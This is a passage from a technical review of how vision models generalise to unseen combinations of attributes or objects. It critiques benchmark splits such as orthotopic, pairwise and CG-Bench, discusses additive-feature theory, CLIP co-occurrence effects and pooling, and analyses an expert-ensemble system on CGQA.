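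| Dataset | Seen | $c=0$ | $c=1$ | $c=2$ | $c=3$ | $c=4$ | $c=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 100.0 | 0 | 85.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | – |
| MPI3D | 99.3 | 0 | 41.6 | 55.6 | 95.0 | 65.5 | 96.0 |
| Cars3D | 92.9 | 0 | 33.9 | 51.0 | – | – | – |
| CLEVR | 100.0 | 0 | 24.7 | 45.5 | 71.7 | – | – |
| dSprites | 100.0 | 0 | 21.4 | 86.7 | 97.9 | – | – |
| I-RAVEN | 100.0 | 0 | 11.3 | 17.5 | – | – | – |

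Most of the other monolithic networks are also close to perfect on seen combinations, fail completely at $c = 0$, and generally lose accuracy as $c$ falls. The dataset matters about as much as $c$. At $c = 1$ the same architecture loses 15 points on Shapes3D and 89 on I-RAVEN, so a score at one value of $c$ on one dataset is a poor guide to performance on another.

The zeros at $c = 0$ are weak evidence about the backbone, because every test image there has at least one value that never occurred in training. The classifier has an output for that value, but training only pushed its score down. Exact-match accuracy will therefore be about zero whatever the backbone has learned, just as an ordinary classifier scores zero on a pair it has no label for.

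The fall is also somewhat irregular. On MPI3D, ResNet-18 drops from 95% at $c = 3$ to 66% at $c = 4$, and most of the other networks drop there too. Because the thresholds move with $c$, the two tests cover different values, and the $c = 4$ test probably contains harder ones. Camposampiero and colleagues list the size, number and position of the removed regions as further choices, which they kept fixed.

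A few low scores have nothing to do with composition. On I-RAVEN at $c = 2$, the network ConvNeXt-Base got 0% of its training images right in all three runs, although it scored 42% on the harder $c = 1$ test. Its test score at $c = 2$ was also zero, which would look like a failure to generalise if the training accuracy were not reported.

Pretrained networks generally did worse than the same architectures trained from scratch. On CLEVR at $c = 1$, ResNet-101 scored 36% from scratch and 15% after pretraining. The study tried only three pretrained networks, two ResNets and a DenseNet, all pretrained on ImageNet-1k and fine-tuned on images shrunk to 64 or 128 pixels. On Cars3D the pretrained versions were also much worse on seen combinations, so part of the gap comes from a poor fit to the new data. These results don't show how CLIP or DINOv2 would do.

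Camposampiero and colleagues trained a ResNet-101 for up to 240 times the usual number of steps on three datasets, and it still didn't learn to combine attributes. They also made MPI3D more like real data by corrupting labels on 10% of the training images and dropping the labels of two attributes. A ResNet-50's accuracy still rose steadily with the index, from 38% at $c = 1$ to 75% at $c = 3$.

### One pair of attributes at a time

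Pairwise evaluation, the older method, trains a separate network for each pair of attributes, holds out about 10% of that pair's combinations, and has the network predict only those two attributes. Five attributes require ten networks, compared with one for the orthotopic split.

Orthotopic scores were 11.6% lower on average, while accuracy on seen combinations hardly differed. Any network would show such a difference, because the orthotopic split leaves out 40% of the data instead of 10% and requires the network to get more answers right at once. Both methods ranked the types of network similarly.

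Pairwise evaluation can show which attributes cause failures. The only pair tested on dSprites was shape with size, and most monolithic networks scored exactly 0% on its unseen combinations after a perfect score on the seen ones. The orthotopic test at $c = 1$ was easier for them, presumably because many of its images combine a shape with an unfamiliar position rather than an unfamiliar size. Shape with size was also hard in MPI3D and I-RAVEN. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026), a study of image-generating networks, gives a possible reason. In its data, the same size value covers a different number of pixels for different shapes, so a network can't learn what "large" looks like independently of the shape.

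### How many combinations to leave out

The number of missing combinations matters as well as their pattern. In *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026), accuracy on unseen combinations fell as the researchers left out more of them, and larger training sets brought only limited gains. The earlier diffusion study found the same for colours and shapes, with accuracy of 38% when training covered a quarter of the grid and 100% when it covered three-quarters.

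That study also trained on five random halves of the combinations. Four gave 100% and one gave 87.5%. Retraining on a single half had already given results from 69% to 100%, so *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* concludes that which combinations are missing matters less than how many.

This seems to contradict the results on dSprites, but the two experiments vary different things. With only two attributes, an unseen combination of familiar values always has $c = 1$, so $c$ cannot vary. Random splits also spread the held-out combinations fairly evenly over the grid, whereas an orthotopic split concentrates them in blocks. The conclusion is safe for random splits of two attributes, but there is no reason to extend it further. It applies to benchmarks made of object pairs, such as CGQA, where every new pair shares exactly one object with some training pair. Splits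 of these benchmarks vary in how many pairs are missing and how evenly the missing pairs involve each object.

Kapl and colleagues varied difficulty only by changing the share of possible objects used in training, with each object defined by all its properties. They held out 20% of these objects and trained on 80%, 40% or 20%. On the Super-CLEVR dataset, even the hardest of these settings was about as easy as an ordinary test, so they had to cut the training shares to 10%, 5% and 1%. They suspect that many of the properties in that dataset don't matter for answering the questions. A combination that is new only in such a property adds little difficulty.

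### When the unseen combinations are the hard ones

In synthetic data, a designer can make the combinations roughly equal in difficulty, but combinations in existing photographs and drawings already differ in difficulty. Wang, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Compositional Generalization via Compositional Feature Alignment*, built CG-Bench from four existing image collections, each arranged as a grid of classes and domains. A domain is a setting or style, such as sketches or satellite images from Asia. The network has to name only the class, so a sketch of a horse and a photograph of a horse have the same correct answer. The training data leaves out some combinations of class and domain but includes every class and every domain.

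Wang and colleagues tested CLIP, without fine-tuning, on every combination of class and style in DomainNet (345 classes, six styles) and Office-Home (65 classes, four styles). They held out the 20% of combinations where it did worst, so the unseen combinations are the hardest ones. On DomainNet, CLIP scored 61.7% on the seen combinations and 6.6% on the unseen ones before fine-tuning, and 82.0% and 7.5% after it. Of the final 75-point gap, 55 points existed before fine-tuning.

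DINOv2 was not used to choose the held-out cells, but its accuracy on them stayed below 7% after every kind of fine-tuning, so they seem to be hard for networks in general. Fine-tuning raised CLIP's accuracy by 20 points on the seen cells but by only one point on the held-out cells. Some of that difference may well be a failure to generalise, but nobody knows how much accuracy on the held-out cells would have improved if training had included them. Wang and colleagues' method, which separates class and domain in the features, raised the unseen score from 51.0% to 54.3% on Office-Home and lowered it slightly on DomainNet. These changes are small compared with the gap that the selection created.

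The other two collections have different problems. In iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs, a combination counts as unseen if the training set has 20 or fewer images of it, so the network may have been trained on it. In FMoW, a set of satellite images, the seen score is an average over all images and the unseen score is for the worst region, so the difference between them isn't a compositional gap.

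### When an unseen combination isn't new

Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, argue that many positive results in their field may be artefacts of benchmark design. They study sequences of operations on strings of letters, such as sorting the letters, keeping only the vowels, or returning the most frequent letter. Different sequences can amount to the same function. For example, if the most frequent letter is a vowel, a program can remove the consonants before or after finding that letter and return the same result. A network trained on one of these sequences can get the other right without composing anything.

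To test how equivalent sequences in training affect performance on unseen ones, researchers grouped sequences that gave matching outputs and controlled how many groups appeared in both the training and test sets. Transformers trained only on final answers scored 70% when every unseen sequence had an equivalent in training and 4% when none did. When the operations were chosen so that no two sequences were equivalent, the transformers scored zero. Adding a step that does nothing, which creates equivalents, raised scores to nearly perfect.

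A clean split has to treat even partly matching sequences as equivalent. Pruthi and colleagues grouped two sequences together if they agreed on as few as 1% of inputs. When they required 95% agreement instead, partly matching sequences ended up on both sides of the split, and models scored 84% on the test that was meant to have no shared functions. They conclude that a combination should count as unseen only if its overall effect is new. Transformers that also trained on the intermediate results were nearly perfect on new sequences of familiar length, so such networks can learn these tasks.

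Much of this doesn't carry over to images. A picture of grass and a shirt has no order of operations, and if the network must name every object or attribute, each combination has a different correct answer. A similar problem does arise when the label ignores part of the picture. The original iWildCam treats each of 324 cameras as its own domain, but cameras in similar forests take similar pictures, so an "unseen" combination of deer and camera may look just like one from training. Wang and colleagues therefore regrouped the cameras into six settings.

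Attributes with many close values can also make a held-out combination nearly identical to a training one. The dSprites images have 32 horizontal positions, and the index $c$ does not reflect that neighbouring positions are more alike than opposite edges. Such near-duplicates explain how the network could score 100% on the single combination. Holding out blocks of neighbouring values, as the orthotopic split does, avoids most of them.

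Pruthi and colleagues also found that accuracy fell steadily as operations appeared in different positions, or next to different neighbours, in testing than in training. This applies to images more directly than their other finding. In the $c = 1$ split of 64 combinations, each upper value occurs in four training combinations and each lower value in twelve, and these numbers are reversed in the test set. Some of the loss at $c = 1$ may therefore come from values that were rare in training, as was also suspected for tables in CGQA.

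Results also depend on which kind of part a test recombines. In *COGITAO* (Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues, 2026), networks apply sequences of transformations, such as a rotation and then a shift, to objects on a coloured grid. The best network got 81% of seen sequences right but only 0.1% of unseen two-step ones. Adding the single steps to the training made no difference. But when the researchers kept the transformation the same and raised the number of objects from one or two to three or four, the transformers got between 79% and 90% right.

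### Matching the split to the question

The orthotopic split at $c = 1$ is the most direct test of whether a network represents its attributes separately, because a network that has fused two attributes can't pass it. It is also the best split for comparing a modular design with a monolithic one, as Camposampiero and colleagues did with two specialist architectures. On Shapes3D, an ordinary ResNet-18 already scores about 100% at $c = 2$ and above, so a better design has almost no room to improve. If a network fails at $c = 1$, pairwise tests can show which attributes it confuses.

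A tester who wants to predict performance in use should hold out combinations in the same pattern as they are missing from the real data. If rare combinations are missing more or less at random, a random split is more realistic, and a corner split will underestimate performance. If a whole group of objects has never appeared in a certain setting, it is more realistic to hold out a block. Testing several levels of coverage is more informative than testing one, and each level needs more than one random choice of held-out combinations and more than one training run.

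Tests that use photographs have to control for how difficult each combination is to recognise. One way is to train two networks and swap the training and held-out combinations between them, so that each combination is seen by one network and not the other. The difference in accuracy on the same images then measures the effect of leaving a combination out of training. If training two networks is impractical, the tester can at least score the pretrained network on the training and held-out combinations before fine-tuning, and choose sets on which it does about equally well.

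Tuning should not use the test combinations either. Wang and colleagues chose their settings on validation images from the unseen part of the grid, which gives a method information it wouldn't have in practice. Setting aside a single spare combination for validation is no substitute, because when Camposampiero and colleagues used one to decide which version of a network to keep, the result was slightly worse than with ordinary validation images of seen combinations.

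## Finding why a model fails on unseen combinations

A fair split can show that a model fails on new combinations, but not why. A low score on {grass, shirt} may mean that training paired grass with too few other objects, that the features represent each pair as one thing, that the model relies on whatever usually appears next to a shirt, or that the network blends both objects into one vector. If the model was trained on a sequence of tasks, it may also have forgotten what it learned earlier. These causes need different remedies, and a tester can check for each.

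### Too few distinct combinations

Datasets usually grow in several ways at once. Uselis and colleagues separated three of them: the number of images, the number of values each concept can take, and the number of combinations that training covers. The grid described earlier has two concepts, such as a digit and its colour, each with $n$ values. Every value occurs in exactly $k$ training combinations, so training covers $nk$ of the $n^2$ cells. Other properties, such as position, vary freely within a cell. The main network was a ResNet-50 trained from scratch. The researchers chose the version of each network that did best on the unseen combinations, so their scores are a best case.

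When each concept had three values and each value appeared in two training combinations, the networks were nearly perfect on seen combinations, but their accuracy at naming coloured digits fell by about 78 points on unseen ones. In every dataset, accuracy fell much less for at least one concept, such as hue in Shapes3D, where it fell by 17 points. The design may explain the drop for digits. Each colour appears with two of the three digits in training, so the networks can use colour to rule out the third digit, which is always the right answer in the test.

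To vary only the number of images, the researchers trained on up to four times as many pictures of the same three cells. The gap stayed at 60 to 80 points. This was almost inevitable, because each value occurred in only one combination. If every 3 is red and every red digit is a 3, a model can't learn from any number of pictures whether the label refers to the digit or the colour. A second experiment, on the photographs of MPI3D, is more informative because each value occurred in two combinations. More images of the same cells didn't help there either.

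Covering more cells in training improved accuracy on unseen combinations. On coloured digits with ten values per concept and 60,000 training images in both cases, accuracy rose from 66.0% with four combinations per value to 95.1% with eight, even though each cell had half as many images. A vision transformer's accuracy rose from 71.0% to 94.5% with the same change. Having more values per concept also helped, even when the number of combinations per value stayed fixed and training therefore covered a smaller share of the table. Perhaps a network can't easily memorise which colours go with which digits once there are many of each.

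Berlot-Attwell, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Attribute Diversity Determines the Systematicity Gap in VQA*, found much the same in visual question answering, where a model answers written questions about a picture. Their dataset, CLEVR-HOPE, contains rendered images of blocks that vary in size, colour, material and shape. For each of 29 pairs of values, such as rubber and cylinder, they removed the pair from the training images and questions, then trained LXMERT, a transformer, on up to 560,000 examples. More examples raised accuracy, but the drop on the unseen pair levelled off at 5 to 6 points.

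That average combines very different results for different kinds of attribute. The drop levelled off at 7 to 14 points for pairs of attributes with six possible combinations, such as two materials and three shapes, but was close to zero for pairs with 16 or more, such as eight colours and three shapes. Colour might be an easier attribute, so the researchers also used only colour and shape, training on 4, 8, 16 or 24 of their combinations. The drop was again larger with fewer combinations. One weakness of the study is that LXMERT gets its visual input from a pretrained object detector, which may already separate shapes from materials.

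The researchers also tested Tensor-NMN, which assembles a network from modules to suit each question, on six of the pairs. Its drop levelled off too, and in scenes with several objects the drop also depended on the variety of combinations, so modules did not remove the need for varied data.

To check whether a model fails because its training data has too few combinations, a tester can add combinations while keeping the total number of images fixed, then add images while keeping the combinations fixed. If only the first change improves accuracy on unseen combinations, the training data lacked variety. The gap on CGQA stopped narrowing at about 300 images per pair, which fits this pattern.

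### Features that encode a pair as one thing

A network can tell all its training combinations apart without having separate features for their parts. It may, for example, have one feature for red squares and another for blue circles, and nothing that responds to red in general. Uselis and colleagues looked for this with a balanced set of images that covered every combination, including those missing from training. They fitted a linear classifier on all the combinations to see whether the features contain each concept at all. They then measured how well a sum of one vector per concept reproduces the features:

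$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_{x} \lVert f(x) - \sum_i u_{c_i(x)} \rVert^2}{\sum_{x} \lVert f(x) - \bar f \rVert^2}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the feature vector of image $x$, $\bar f$ is the average over all images, and $u_{c_i(x)}$ is the vector for the image's value of concept $i$. If $R^2$ is 1, the features are exactly such a sum. The results fell into three phases with rough boundaries.

| Share of combinations in training | Concepts readable by a classifier fitted on all combinations | Sum of concept vectors | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
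|---|---|---|---|
| under 10% | poorly (below 80%) | poor fit | about chance |
| 25–75% | yes (about 100%) | partial fit | 60–80% |
| over 75% | yes (about 100%) | $R^2$ above 0.8 | above 90% on most datasets |

In the middle phase, the features contain both concepts, but the network's own classifier, trained only on seen combinations, misclassifies many unseen ones. To detect this case, a tester can fit two simple classifiers on the same frozen features, one using the seen combinations and the other using all combinations, and score both on new images of the unseen combinations. If only the second does well, the information is present but the features arrange it differently for new combinations. If both do badly, the backbone never learned the concepts properly.

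### Why additive features carry over

Suppose the features are an exact sum, $f(a,b) = u(a) + v(b)$, where $a$ is, say, a colour and $b$ a kind of fruit. Then three combinations determine a fourth:

$$f(a_2,b_1) + f(a_1,b_2) - f(a_1,b_1) = u(a_2) + v(b_1) + u(a_1) + v(b_2) - u(a_1) - v(b_1) = f(a_2,b_2)$$

In words, a green apple is a green banana plus a yellow apple minus a yellow banana.

For ten colours and ten fruits, the first row and first column of the table are enough. They contain 10 + 10 − 1 = 19 cells, and the formula fills in the other 81. In general, fewer than 19 cells are not enough, because there are 20 unknown vectors and the only change to them that leaves every cell the same is adding one vector to every $u$ and subtracting it from every $v$.

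The known cells also have to be linked by shared colours or fruits. If colours 1 to 5 occur only with fruits 1 to 5, and colours 6 to 10 only with fruits 6 to 10, then even knowing all 50 of those cells gives no information about colour 1 with fruit 6.

The theorem of Uselis and colleagues assumes a feature extractor whose features are exactly additive over the whole table, and $n$ vectors for each of two concepts that together span a space of dimension $2n-1$. Under these assumptions, $k = 2$ combinations per value are enough to learn a linear classifier that is right on all $n(n-2)$ unseen combinations. With ten values per concept, a classifier trained on 20 combinations is right on the other 80. The theorem uses 20 cells instead of 19 because it counts combinations per value.

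The proof also relies on a particular training set, in which value $i$ of the first concept occurs with values $i$ and $i+1$ of the second, and the last value wraps round to the first. This links all the values in one ring. Each of these combinations must have the same number of images, with the other properties evenly spread.

Two details of the published argument need correcting. The proof treats the $2n$ equations as independent, but the $n$ equations for cells $(i,i)$ add up to the same total as the other $n$, so one is redundant. The conclusion still holds because the proof also centres each concept's vectors to sum to zero, which supplies the missing equation. The dimension condition is slightly too weak as stated. If $u(1)-u(2)$ equals $v(1)-v(2)$, the combinations (1,2) and (2,1) have identical features and no classifier can separate them, even though the dimension can still be $2n-1$.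 The last step of the proof rules this out by requiring that the differences within one concept share no direction with the differences within the other.

Pairs of objects pose a further problem because both parts come from the same list. In the earlier example, the training pairs are {door, shirt}, {shirt, table}, {grass, table} and {door, grass}. Suppose that each picture's features are the sum of two object vectors. Adding any vector $w$ to grass and shirt and subtracting it from door and table changes none of the four training pictures, but it moves {grass, shirt} by $2w$. The training pictures therefore don't determine the features of the unseen pair, even if features are perfectly additive. Training on {door, table} as well would determine them, since {grass, shirt} = {door, shirt} + {grass, table} − {door, table}. A split of object pairs should therefore include at least one group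 of three objects whose three pairs all occur in training.

Pretrained networks only partly have this additive structure. Uselis and colleagues took frozen features from CLIP, DINOv2 and two other pretrained networks, estimated the concept vectors from two combinations per concept value, and used them to classify the remaining combinations. In each dataset, the best network exceeded 90% accuracy on at least one concept, but none classified every concept correctly. CLIP did best on colour, and DINOv2 did best on shape, scale and orientation.

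The variety of combinations again mattered when the researchers instead fitted small neural classifiers on the frozen features. On a dataset of abstract shapes, DINOv2's accuracy on unseen combinations rose from 70% to 95% as the share of combinations used for fitting rose from 25% to 93%. CLIP's rose from 64% to 84%. Pretraining gave both models an advantage over a network trained from scratch, but the classifiers still needed many combinations.

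Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, proved that additive features are necessary under certain conditions. They require that a linear classifier, fitted by gradient descent on any permitted training set, gets every combination right and gives the same probabilities whichever permitted set it used. When each concept has two values, features that allow this must be additive, and changing one concept must shift them at right angles to the shift from changing another. Uselis and colleagues (2026) call the requirement of identical probabilities an idealisation, so a network whose features lack this exact structure could still pass an ordinary test. They found this structure in part in CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models, and the models that had more of it did better on unseen combinations.

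### Disentangled features can still fail

Researchers had earlier hoped that a network would recombine concepts if its features were disentangled, meaning that each of its internal numbers tracked one property, such as shape or horizontal position. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* using autoencoders, which compress an image into a few numbers and redraw it from them.

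Every model accurately redrew dSprites images missing from its training data when the gap was only one of 243 combinations of property ranges. But all the models failed, however disentangled they were, when the training data had no squares in the right half of the picture. The more disentangled models tended to draw the most similar shape they had seen at that position. A decoder given the true property values as input also failed.

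*Lost in Latent Space* (2022), a follow-up by Montero, Bowers and colleagues, traced part of the failure to the encoder, the half of the model that turns an image into numbers. The encoder gave unseen combinations numbers too close to those of familiar ones. Encoders trained directly to output the true property values made the same mistake, so the task of drawing images isn't the cause.

This is consistent with the theorem on additive features, which requires the sum to hold for exactly the unseen combinations. Disentanglement scores describe how a network arranges the properties overall, so a network can score highly while misplacing the few combinations it has never seen. Results in the wider literature are also mixed. Camposampiero and colleagues cite some studies that found no reliable link between disentanglement and compositional generalisation, and others that found a benefit in specific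 settings.

The autoencoders correctly redrew rooms whose combinations of floor and wall colour were left out of training. Floor and wall occupy different pixels, so a network can learn each one separately. But shape and position jointly decide the same pixels, and the network has to learn how they interact. By this reasoning, a wilted sunflower is a hard combination because the wilting and the flower affect the same pixels, while two objects in separate cells of a CGQA grid are an easy one. That may be one reason why the gap on CGQA is small.

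*Learning by Analogy* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general account of which interactions training must cover. It models an image as the product of a hierarchy of hidden causes. For example, "peacock" leads to a beak, wings and a colourful tail, and the beak interacts with rice when the bird eats. A model that has seen peacocks, and chickens eating rice, has therefore seen the parts and interactions needed for a peacock eating rice.

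Their theorem states when this works. Call the direct causes of a hidden variable $z$ its parents, $\mathrm{Pa}(z)$. A new combination $d$ is within reach if, for every $z$, some training combination $\tilde d$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{supp}(\mathrm{Pa}(z) \mid d) \subseteq \mathrm{supp}(\mathrm{Pa}(z) \mid \tilde d)$$

Here $\mathrm{supp}$ denotes the set of values that can occur. The match for each variable can come from a different training combination, so the pecking can come from the chicken and the tail from the peacock. A match is easier to find when each variable has fewer parents, which is why Kong and colleagues argue that sparse hierarchies generalise better. For a shirt on grass, the training data might only need to include some other cloth lying on grass.

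The theorem gives a sufficient condition, although the surrounding text uses "if and only if". It also assumes that the model has learned the true hierarchy, which Kong and colleagues prove possible only under further conditions. One is that the image determines all the hidden variables, which would fail if one object hid another. They applied the idea to image generators, where a penalty that favours sparse attention maps improved results on new combinations. Extending it to classifiers is plausible but still needs testing.

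### Reliance on objects that usually occur together

In natural images, some objects predict others. To measure how much CLIP depends on this, Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, counted words in the captions of LAION-400M and computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of each pair:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

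Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two words occur together with how often they would if they were independent. If "shirt" and "grass" each appeared in 10% of captions, they would appear together in 1% by chance. If they appeared together in only 0.1%, their PMI would be negative. Dividing by $p(a)\,p(b)$, the product of the words' individual frequencies, distinguishes pairs that occur together less often than expected from pairs that are rare only because the words themselves are rare.

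Qu and Xie then generated an image for each of 200,000 pairs and tested whether a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M could name one of the two objects. Accuracy was 14 percentage points lower for the 5% of images with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest. The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97, presumably across groups of images, since a single answer is either right or wrong. The difference in accuracy was only slightly smaller for the largest of four models (13.4 points) than for the smallest (14.8 points).

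Generated images of unusual pairs may be of lower quality, so Qu and Xie also edited real photographs. They pasted a small image of another object, at most a tenth of the photograph's size, into each one at a random place. Accuracy differed by 10 points between high-PMI and low-PMI pairs, although the main object hadn't changed. Fine-tuning CLIP on such edited photographs cut the difference to 1 point on new edits but hardly changed the pattern on the generated images. Anyone who trains a model on one version of this test should therefore measure success on another.

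The paste-in check works for any classifier. In COBJ, for example, pasting a guitar into a street scene, or a shoe into a concert, would show how much the "guitar" score depends on a stage background.

CLIP does not always fail on rare pairs, however. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) built retrieval tests from combinations of objects that never occur together in the pretraining data. How often the individual objects occurred in that data predicted how well CLIP did, across models of different designs and sizes. So a failure on a rare pair may come from a rare object, and a tester should compare the frequencies of the objects and the pair before attributing the failure to the combination.

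### Several objects in one vector

Many classifiers end by averaging. The backbone produces one vector $z_i$ for each of $N$ regions of the image, global average pooling takes their mean, and a linear head scores the mean. Because the head is linear, the score for an object with weights $w$ is the average of its scores in the separate regions:

$$w \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w \cdot z_i$$

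Suppose a classifier is trained on images of single objects and then shown an image containing both grass and a shirt. Its "grass" score falls partly because grass fills fewer regions than it did in the training images. The shirt's regions lower the score further, because the head learned to treat a shirt as evidence against grass.

The equation also lets researchers locate the failure by applying the head to each region before averaging. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) does this on synthetic scenes containing three to five objects from 20 classes, with only one object labelled per training image. It counts a region as correct if the head predicts any object visible there. If the region predictions are correct but the image prediction is wrong, the averaging caused the error. If the region predictions are also wrong, the backbone has probably already mixed neighbouring objects,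 since its later layers combine information from large parts of the image.

Few experiments train on single objects and test on several without changing anything else. The One2multi test described earlier also switches from generated images to photographs. *Deep learning guided image-based droplet sorting for on-demand selection and analysis* (2019) is a cleaner case from biology. It trained networks to find droplets that contain a single cell. When a droplet also held a second kind of object, the networks classified the cells correctly only if their training had included such mixtures. Two networks, each trained to find one kind of object in the presence of the other, could together pick out droplets with exactly one of each, but the combination wasn't new to them.

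The same test is easy to run on CGQA's grid. The first image has grass in one cell and black in the other three, and the second adds a shirt in another cell. The drop in the "grass" score from the first image to the second directly measures how much the shirt interferes with recognising grass.

Averaging causes a worse problem when a model must tell which attribute belongs to which object. If each object's features are the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, a green cylinder with a purple cone has the total $u(\text{green}) + v(\text{cylinder}) + u(\text{purple}) + v(\text{cone})$, and so does a purple cylinder with a green cone. The additive structure that lets a network recombine the attributes of one object therefore makes the two scenes identical after averaging. Slots avoid this by keeping one vector per object.

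### How CLIP-type models are queried

CLIP and similar models also reduce an image to one vector and compare it with one vector for the caption. Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*, argue that this comparison causes more of the failures than the features do. Their benchmark, BISCOR-CTRL, consists of pairs of rendered scenes, each with its own caption. One image might show a red sphere and a blue cylinder, and the other a blue sphere and a red cylinder. A model scores a point only if it matches both images to the right captions and both captions to the right images. Random similarity scores would produce a point 16.7% of the time.

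The researchers kept the networks frozen and changed the matching. They cut the image into many overlapping crops and split the caption into phrases such as "red sphere", keeping the full caption as an extra phrase. They then found the best-matching crop for each phrase and averaged the similarities. The table gives scores in percent.

| Model | Whole image, whole caption | Crops and phrases | of which colour swaps | of which size swaps |
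|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.4 | 24.9 | 76.5 | 4.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | 4.5 | 47.6 | 94.9 | 7.1 |
| SigLIP 2, giant | 4.8 | 56.4 | 96.2 | 18.1 |
| Perception Encoder | 8.5 | 44.7 | 91.3 | 16.9 |
| Perception Encoder, giant | 3.8 | 52.9 | 97.4 | 6.7 |

Accuracy in the first column is far below guessing, which happens when a model gives the same caption the higher score for both images. Using crops greatly improves accuracy on colour swaps. Accuracy on size swaps stays near or below guessing, perhaps because the network receives every crop at the same resolution, which removes information about the object's original size. Accuracy on swaps that involve the number of objects also stays low, between 2.5% and 20.2%.

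The improvement with crops doesn't quite show that the original features were good enough, because the network encodes each crop afresh and so produces new features from pictures that contain little more than one object. Miranda and colleagues tested this more directly by encoding the whole image once and training a small transformer to match the frozen features of image patches with those of caption words. This raised the Perception Encoder's score from 8.5% to 30.0%, while fine-tuning the entire network and keeping the old comparison reached only 9.8%. CLIP rose from 1.4% to 15.1%, which is still slightly below guessing. The method of comparing images with captions therefore accounts for part of the failure, and how large a part depends on the model.

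### Whether large models still fail in 2026

*CompoSET* (October 2026) tested 22 CLIP-type models on pairs that differ by a single controlled edit. All scored at or below chance, including those trained with added, deliberately misleading captions. Most of them score above chance on earlier benchmarks, so those benchmarks probably allow shortcuts. Larger models did only modestly better.

The result covers models that compare one image vector with one text vector. *CompoSET* also evaluates models that generate text, including the leading commercial ones, but reports them separately because they choose between options in a prompt and their scores aren't comparable. Single-edit tests measure whether a model can tell two arrangements of familiar parts apart, which is a precondition for recognising a new arrangement. However, the model may already have seen the correct combination.

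There is less evidence about language models that reason through a task. Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues gave frontier language models their grid puzzles with worked examples in the prompt. In results from February 2026, these models failed in ways similar to the small networks trained from scratch. Stronger models have come out since, and the puzzles are abstract grids, so the finding is a poor guide to how a current model would handle a photograph of a shirt on grass.

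## Training one specialist per object or attribute

If a network misclassifies a picture of grass and a shirt because it learned shirts alongside the objects they usually appear with, a designer can instead train several small networks, each on pictures of single objects, and combine their outputs with a fixed rule. No part of this system trains on pairs, so no part can learn that shirts go with doors. Quarantiello and colleagues built such a system for CGQA.

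### Seven experts on a grid

Seven ResNet-18 experts each cover three of CGQA's 21 kinds of object. Images of these objects were cropped from GQA photographs, about 11,000 per kind, and resized to 98 × 98 pixels, the size of a CGQA cell. Each expert has four outputs, one for each of its own kinds and one called "other". For example, an expert that covers door, shirt and hat should classify a picture of grass as "other". On test crops, the experts averaged 88% accuracy.

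To classify a CGQA image, the system goes through three steps, none of which involves training:

1. It cuts the image into cells and keeps the two that contain objects.
2. It runs all seven experts on each of those cells and takes each expert's highest-scoring output.
3. It joins the object named for one cell with the object named for the other.

Quarantiello and colleagues tested this on CGQA's ordinary test images, 100 for each of the 100 training pairs. The system named the correct pair 58% of the time. They also ran four continual-learning methods, and the best, the replay method ER, reached 26%.

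The continual learners had trained on all 100 pairs, while the experts had trained only on single objects, so every pair was new to them. But the system splits each pair before passing it to the experts, so they saw only single objects in the test too. The 58% therefore depends on how well the experts recognise isolated objects and how well the rule merges their outputs. The system should do about equally well on CGQA's held-out pairs, apart from the effect of different object frequencies, because its compositional gap is close to zero by design.

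### Where the accuracy goes

If the system identified each object correctly 88% of the time, independently of the other, it would get $0.88^2 \approx 77\%$ of the pairs right. It got 58%, which implies an accuracy of about $\sqrt{0.58} \approx 76\%$ per object. So it loses about 12 points per object on top of the experts' ordinary mistakes.

The 88% is one expert's accuracy at choosing among four outputs, whereas a cell needs seven correct outputs. The expert that covers the object has to name it, and the other six have to output "other". Call the first probability $r$ and the chance that an unrelated expert wrongly names one of its own objects $f$. If any such false alarm spoils the answer and the errors are independent, then

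$$P(\text{cell correct}) = r\,(1-f)^6$$

With $r = 0.88$, a false-alarm rate of 2.4% is enough to lower per-cell accuracy to 0.76, which explains the whole loss. If unrelated experts had a false-alarm rate of 12%, equal to their average error, accuracy would be $0.88^7 \approx 0.41$ per cell and 17% per image. The actual score is much higher, so either the experts are more reliable on unfamiliar objects than on their own, or the system has a way of resolving conflicts between them.

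Quarantiello and colleagues' formula takes every expert's top output, but they don't describe what to do when two experts name different objects for one cell, or when all seven output "other". Choosing the object with the highest score isn't a safe solution, because the experts trained separately and their scores may not be on the same scale.

The training mix probably made false alarms more common. Each expert's own three kinds of object, at 11,000 crops each, made up about three-quarters of its training images, and roughly a quarter were "other". On CGQA, 18 of the 21 kinds, or 86%, are "other" for any given expert. A network trained on images where its own objects are common will tend to name them too often where they are rare.

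Some false alarms may be correct detections. The box around a building usually contains a door, but if the door expert detects it, the benchmark counts the answer as wrong because its label for that cell is "building".

The 58% could also be too high. CGQA keeps its training and test crops apart, but the experts' training crops follow GQA's split into training and test data. Quarantiello and colleagues don't say whether they removed the crops that appear in CGQA's test images. If they didn't, an expert may have trained on some of the crops it later had to recognise.

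Quarantiello and colleagues trained a single ResNet on all 21 kinds of object to give their continual learners a good start, but they don't report how well that network classifies the cells on its own. It gives one answer per cell, so clashes can't arise. Without its score, nobody can tell whether seven experts are better than one network, or whether the whole benefit came from cutting the image into cells.

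### An uneven comparison

The experts were trained with a label for every object, and Liao and colleagues deliberately withhold these labels in CGQA. The system also seems to have had the location of each cell. Locating objects is easy on a fixed grid with black gaps but much harder in a photograph.

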